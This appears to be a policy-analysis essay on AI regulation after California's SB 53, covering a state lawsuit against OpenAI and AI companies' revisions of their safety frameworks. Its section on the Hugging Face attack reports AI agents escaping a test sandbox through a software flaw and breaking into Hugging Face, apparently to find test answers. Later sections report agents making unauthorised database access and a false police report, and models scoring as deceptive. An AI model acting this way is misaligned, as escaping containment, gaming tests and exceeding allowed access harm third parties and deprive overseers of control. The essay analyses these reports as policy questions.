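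California's SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. Although California wants the federal government to leave it free to regulate frontier models, the law bars the state's cities and counties from doing so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of how good OpenAI's models were at hacking, which the company ran in July 2026, a few weeks after Trump's order. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and confined the models to an isolated network whose only way out was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They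 then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

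KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED adds that the law excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running, but this is less certain. The law also counts it as a critical incident if a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The exception is for tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the incident was reportable, although exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception.

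The legislature's amendments helped create the gap. One amendment to SB 53 made certain types of incident reportable only if they cause harm. New York's original RAISE bill would have covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request and gave clear evidence of an increased risk, a description that fits the attack fairly well. The final version largely adopted California's definitions instead.

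The federal review would not have helped much either, because it happens shortly before a developer shares a finished model with outsiders, and OpenAI's models escaped during testing.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two older bodies of law rather than SB 53. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

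The state's fraud argument relies on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored signs that agents had already escaped. A broken safety pledge may therefore count as deception even where no AI law covers it. The Obama administration had expected violations of its voluntary privacy codes to be treated the same way.

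Each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law carries a $2,500 penalty for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, but it could count differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The state's other demands probably matter more, since it wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

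OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint, however, accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited copies of messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The court has not ruled on these allegations.

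Pusateri's objection to being singled out has some support from a separate case, in which four campaign groups have used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' agents were involved in many other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

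The lawsuits could lead to stricter rules without a new statute if a judge orders specific safeguards. But such an order would come slowly and bind only the defendants, and judges would have to choose technical requirements without a regulator's staff.

### Proposals for stricter law

According to John Coffee's theory of financial regulation, the attack came at a time when reformers should be able to pass laws that would normally fail. Two federal proposals made since the attack go well beyond disclosure, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

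Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions would catch existing systems. That is a serious drafting problem, but legislators could fix it by narrowing the list of traits. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

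Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

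| | SB 53 | Amodei's outline | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Disclose whether it happened | Required | Development paused |
| Government power to stop a model | None | Yes, before or during training | A ban set by statute |
| Rules for models still in development | Disclosure of risks from internal use | Evaluators on site and a waiting period | Ban on systems with listed traits |

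Amodei's outline would restore much of what SB 1047 lost, including outside checks and a way to stop a dangerous model. It would also apply during development, when the Hugging Face attack began.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic does have an interest, because it can afford evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor can. Registration under EU law favoured the established credit rating agencies in the same way. But a rule that suits the company proposing it may still be a good one. The charge would be stronger if the final bill set tests around Anthropic's own methods or applied in full to small companies. Legislators can protect small companies with a revenue threshold like SB 53's, but they would find it harder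 to avoid relying on Anthropic's methods, because few people outside the leading companies know how to test these models.

A smaller change could come sooner in the states. Wiener told KQED that SB 53 is still strong but that the work is not finished. From January 2027, California's technology department must advise legislators each year on which developers the law should cover. Legislators could also require companies to report any unauthorised intrusion by a model into someone else's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt. That amendment would have covered the July attack and would not require prior agreement on how safe a frontier model should be.

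## How AI companies changed their own frameworks as the laws took effect

SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what to promise. Anthropic, which had published the first such framework in 2023, wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept the original voluntary. Two months later it dropped the original's best-known promise, to stop if it could not make a model safe enough.

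### Why the law discourages detailed promises

A company's risk of a penalty under SB 53 depends on how it words its framework. Suppose one company promises to consider delaying any model that seems too dangerous, and another promises not to release a model that fails more than half of a named safety test. If both release models that fail 60% of the test, only the second has clearly broken its promise, although it promised the public more.

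The fines alone should not matter much. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. A fine that small gives a company little reason either to weaken its framework or to keep a promise that would delay a profitable model. Investigations, court orders and bad publicity do more harm, and a company can reduce its exposure to them by promising less.

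California can still change this incentive. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. If officials insist on specific safeguards, vague wording will protect companies less.

### Anthropic's three documents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It matched dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, which includes filters against requests for help with biological weapons and stronger protection for model weights.

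*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund at the think tank GovAI, points to an exception to this promise. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024.

On 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first detailed plan of its kind from a major AI company. Anthropic said the new document would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It released version 3.0 of that policy on 24 February 2026.

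The middle column below relies on Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework, Gallagher's reading of it and the terms of SB 53.

| | Voluntary policy, May 2025 | Compliance framework, December 2025 | Voluntary policy 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, unless rivals lack them | Tiers of risk, with no binding safeguards attached | For the most capable models only: delay if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its close rivals can show their models are safe and it cannot match them |
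| Security of model weights | ASL-3, with protection against state-backed thieves at higher levels | A description of how the company protects weights | ASL-3 stays; protection against state-backed thieves becomes a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Thresholds | Safeguards set for two levels beyond current capabilities; two thresholds for automated AI research | Tiers for cyberattacks, four kinds of weapon, sabotage and loss of control | Safeguards set for the next level only; one threshold for AI research, at the higher of the two old levels |
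| Risk reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | The law's own reporting duties apply | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some unreleased models |
| Outside review | Expert input on the company's assessments | The law asks for a description of any outside assessment | A full published review, but only if a report covers an extremely capable model and has significant redactions |

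Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Its commitments became less ambitious for future models, whose risks will probably be greater.

Version 3.0 removed the research threshold two weeks after Anthropic decided, on 10 February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out this level of ability was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so it did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

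The new reports on overall risk are a substantial addition. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages just on misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and also covers unreleased models. But Anthropic still decides what to redact, and in most cases nobody outside the company has to check its conclusions.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. On 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

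Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. This was not a new commitment, since Anthropic was always free to pause. Version 3.2 did more for outside checking by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The Trust oversees the company's public mission and has no financial stake in the company. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but narrowed guaranteed access to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

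Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also narrows the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. But if other sources of progress slowed, the yearly gain might have fallen to 3 times without AI doing research, and stayed at 9 times with it. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it (3 × 3 = 9), but the models would not cross the threshold on this test because the overall pace had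 not changed.

That is a reasonable way to detect runaway acceleration, which Anthropic wants the threshold to do. But the same threshold also determines when a full outside review becomes mandatory. Anthropic could therefore depend on AI for much of its research before it had to undergo that review, unless the trust asked for one earlier.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, describes Anthropic as having a thin binding document and a fuller voluntary one. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. In December it added that, under the law, companies' commitments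 "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic then openly abandoned a commitment in its voluntary document, which it had kept outside the law.

Although the binding document is thinner in other respects, it covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which are not among the risk categories in version 3.0.

Anthropic's official explanation for the change is competition. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Competition is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but the old promise already included an exception that would have covered this situation.

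Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a fuller explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written as a personal view. The old policy would have required security against state-backed thieves if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next major thresholds. Karnofsky thought the company could achieve this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though Karnofsky does not think this led them to make unreasonable judgements.

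This is the best argument for the change, but it is an equally good argument for Anthropic to have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. When banks had a similar reason to choose favourable risk models, regulators kept the capital requirement and added the output floor. Karnofsky answers that suitable reviewers barely exist yet, and that an unfair verdict would be hard to rebut without revealing secrets.

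Karnofsky also provides evidence that firm promises can work. Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) became stronger than they would have been without the policy, because many departments had to cooperate to meet a public goal. Karnofsky thinks this succeeded because the goal was difficult but achievable. Version 3.0 therefore introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of such goals, which are public but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of them in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system that it judged at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the outside participants in its reward programme. The goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set it.

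Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They regret losing the commitment to pause, because stopping would have been a credible warning to the public, and a report admitting high risk will cause less alarm. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would stop, and they prefer candour to a promise it would not keep. They also value the new reports, especially those on unreleased models.

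Their hardest criticism for Anthropic to answer is that it could have made less demanding promises. It could have guaranteed a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither promise would have forced the company to stop while rivals continued, or given staff much reason to understate what a model could do.

### What part the law played

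Anthropic has two documents because of SB 53. If it had used its May 2025 policy to comply, a court could have enforced the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. According to a footnote in version 3.0, the company handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents.

The law is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic had also loosened the policy before the signing. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring that standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. And by February 2026 the compliance framework already kept the voluntary policy largely outside SB 53, so removing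 the promise brought little extra protection under that law.

Voluntary policies still carried some legal risk. In its case against OpenAI, California treats public safety assurances as possible fraud, and a court could view a voluntary policy the same way. But the state sued nearly nine months after version 3.0, so the case cannot have prompted the rewrite, although lawyers may have foreseen the argument.

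The laws may have had more influence on what Anthropic added. Williams and Freund note that the risk reports contain broadly the same information that companies must give officials under SB 53 and the EU code. Writing a public version therefore takes less extra work. Like the state laws, the new policy requires more disclosure and fewer commitments to act.

Company policies also influence laws. Karnofsky observes that legislators prefer to require what developers already do. If so, Anthropic's promise to pause was useful to legislators even if Anthropic never acted on it, and dropping the promise makes a law with the same requirement harder to pass.

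### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks. Some of these frameworks include exceptions that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both companies wrote these clauses before SB 53 became law, so the clauses are better evidence of competitive pressure than of legal caution. TikTok similarly made its fact-checking promises conditional on what rivals did.

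The most important dispute since SB 53 took effect concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity, and Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards might therefore never apply, because the company could not establish that a model had the ability. Two outside analysts, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear.

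Google faced a similar complaint that month over an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from this that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. Google may have run every evaluation it promised, but users could not see the results when the update came out.

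xAI had the clearest rule and broke it soonest, at least on a plain reading. Under its August 2025 framework, it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control is, if anything, a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

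xAI's next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it can be "just below the threshold" only if it is the share of dishonest answers.) The limit may have encouraged xAI to make the model more honest, or only to get its score under 50%.

Outsiders could check xAI's conduct within days because the company had published a number. OpenAI's wording was less precise, and it led to an argument that nobody had the authority to settle before the release. If a law enforces whatever a company writes, less precise wording is safer for the company.

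### The delays of late 2026

Two decisions in late 2026 suggest that companies will sometimes hold back without a clear duty to. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

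On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

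No law is known to have required either company's decision, and there is no public sign that the European Commission used its power to restrict models. The decisions also contradict some expectations from earlier in the year. Karnofsky had not believed that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely. Anthropic held back nine months after giving up its promise to pause, so in this case the company did not become less cautious after weakening its written policy.

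However, smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Karnofsky's prediction about significant slowdowns may therefore still be right.

The companies were also under legal pressure. California was investigating OpenAI by the end of September, and the EU was questioning Anthropic in November. Both companies may also have hoped to avoid a costlier law, as Segerson and Miceli's model predicts. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, and presented the company's steps as a demonstration of the legislation proposed in the same essay. That fits the view that voluntary practice prepares the way for law, since Anthropic was asking for rules that would also bind its rivals.

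Anthropic had not added the November measures to its Responsible Scaling Policy by 2 December, although Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap already included a plan for a policy on the pace of development. If that policy states which security and alignment improvements must be in place before a training run starts, outsiders will be able to check whether Anthropic waited for them. If it sets only a waiting period, Anthropic could comply without making the next model any safer.
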